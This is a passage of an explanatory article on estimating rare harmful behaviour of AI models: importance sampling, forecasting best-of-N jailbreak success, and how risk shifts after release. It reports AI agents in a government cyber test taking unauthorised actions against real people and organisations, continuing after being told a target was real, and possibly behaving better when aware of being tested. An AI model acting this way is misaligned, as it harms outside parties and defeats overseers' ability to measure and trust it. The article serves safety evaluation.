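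This calculation may make the judge look more accurate than it is, because models refuse in different styles and the judge may misclassify some refusals more often than others. People could check this directly by reading the flagged answers. When only one or two of the 10,000 answers to a request are flagged, this takes a few minutes and would show whether the request belongs in the count.

### Estimating a rare rate from fewer answers

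Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, and even that many are too few to detect very rare behaviour. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that 500 ordinary answers include one is only about 5%. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution in which the rare outcome is common and then corrects for the change.

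Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives the answer $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The researchers draw answers from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, with probabilities $Q(y)$, and average the quantity $h(y)P(y)/Q(y)$. Its expectation is

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y),$$

which is exactly the harmful-answer rate of the model under test. The $Q(y)$ cancels, so the estimate is right on average however much the modified model differs, as long as it can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

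Suppose, as an ideal case, that the modified model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and that each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. About 100 of 500 answers are then harmful, and each has a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is $100/2{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be equally precise.

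Real answers do not all change by the same factor. If the modified model rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often, that answer has a very large weight. Most samples will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, and the few that include it will give one that is far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the modified model with the original and choosing the version that should give the most stable estimates.

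In their tests, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling for two other unwanted behaviours, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 leave a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and one published estimate is five in a trillion, far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary answers. Both methods also used the same judge, so their agreement does not show that the judge was right. The estimation method requires access to the inside of a model, which outside testers often do not have.

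### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Someone who wants one harmful answer can keep trying. The attack success rate after $N$ attempts is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. This is pass@k with success defined as getting a harmful answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts this rate for 1,000 attempts from the results of 100.

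The obvious method uses each request's observed success rate, and it underestimates the risk. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing in all of the first 100 attempts. The method would then predict that the request never succeeds, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. They choose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. This allows for the possibility that requests with no successes so far are merely difficult. The share of requests that never succeed in $N$ attempts then follows the same power law as the miss rate for tasks of unequal difficulty, with $\alpha$ as the exponent. If $A_n$ is the measured success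 rate after $n$ attempts, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast is 84% for 1,000 attempts and 94% for 10,000. Reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts, or about 1,350 if $\alpha$ were 0.8. In one passage the paper says that success rises faster when $\alpha$ is small, but its formula implies that success rises faster when $\alpha$ is large.

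The researchers tested three automated attacks on two models with 159 harmful requests and two different judges. Across the twelve combinations, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their largest error was about 6 points. In one case the true rate was 75.2%, their forecast was 74.3% and the obvious method gave 63.4%. When they fitted the distribution to only 40 of the requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points, so the method does not need a very large set of requests.

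One attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the attacks by their first attempt would have prioritised the wrong defence against an attacker who can try fifteen times.

The choice of judge mattered more than the forecasting error. For the same attack and model, the actual success rate after 1,000 attempts differed between the two judges by about 4 percentage points on average, and by nearly 10 in one case. A forecast can therefore match one judge's results closely and still be a poor guide to how many answers people would recognise as harmful.

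As with the earlier forecasts of pass@k, the forecast for much larger numbers of attempts depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. With a Beta distribution, the forecast always approaches 100%, even if the model will never answer some requests.

### Rare actions by AI agents

AI agents can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. Each run may take hours, so testers have far fewer draws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of new models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of these runs, AISI found a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations outside the test.

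| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity.

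The clean records of the other five models are weak evidence about how each of them behaves. If each had about nine runs, a model with a 28% chance of such behaviour per run would still have a clean record one time in twenty.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The instructions also did not forbid actions on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The 21% is therefore evidence that such behaviour can happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often it would happen in a business.

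The rate in ordinary use could be far lower and still matter. At a ten-thousandth of this test's rate, a million runs would contain about 21 with unauthorised actions. Estimating such a low rate would take many more runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, but does not give the results. If the scan had found no unauthorised actions and missed none, the average rate over those tests would be below about one in 13,000 at 95% confidence.

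Testers can also make a rare event easier to study by starting new runs from a point just before it occurred in an earlier one. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI did this in a follow-up by giving Mythos 5 a fixed summary of the earlier run and letting it continue. Editing the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Such experiments measure the rate only among runs that have reached that point. The rate over all runs also depends on the chance of getting there, by which the measured rate must be multiplied, and the experiments do not measure that chance.

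### What changes after release

All these forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Suppose 99% of real queries do and cause a failure one time in a million, while the other 1% are of a kind the test left out and fail 1% of the time. A million uses then produce about 100 failures instead of one. Making the test a thousand times larger would not reveal this, because the added queries would all be of the kind already tested.

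Small differences in wording can matter this much. Angell and colleagues had an AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request and estimated the rate of harmful answers for each version. Rewording often changed the rate by several powers of ten. On 100 requests, they then drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated rate:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | The same, riskiest of 25 rewordings |
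|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

They also used a random 30% of all the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is easier than predicting the risk from new subjects. The description suggests that the random split ignored which request each rewording came from. If so, nearly every request had versions in both groups, and because those versions share a subject, the two groups were more alike than a test and real use would be.

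Even with identical queries, a test can also differ from real use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the follow-up work on the AISI incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, a larger test of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the models behave in tests.

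Jones and colleagues assume that users do not adapt their queries to the model's answers. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 1.7%. If each user asks one question once, that query will probably cause no harm. But an attacker who finds it can repeat it until it succeeds, which takes about 60 attempts on average. Users can also share a successful query, so that one the test counted as one in 100,000 becomes common. Aggregate risk is therefore more useful when users act independently, and worst-query risk is more useful when people search for weaknesses and share them.

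A developer can reduce the number of failures by repairing flaws as they appear. Suppose a model has a hundred separate flaws, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses. Without repairs, ten million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. If the developer notices every failure and removes the flaw at once, there can never be more than a hundred failures, and after a million uses about 37 of the flaws remain. Repairs do not help if the first failure is a catastrophe, or if nobody notices it.

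Repairs also make old test results less informative. A developer who fixes every failure in a test and then reruns it will find no failures, even if the model is no safer on any other query. Only new queries from the same source can show whether the repair worked on other queries, and the limit of $3/n$ applies only to those new queries. A new version of the model may also change the elicitation probability of every query, including those that used to be safe.

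Forecasts that extrapolate much further remain untested. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. The researchers suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries after release and update the forecast as those queries arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and reveal changes in what people ask, but only for the kinds of behaviour the developer already knows to look for.
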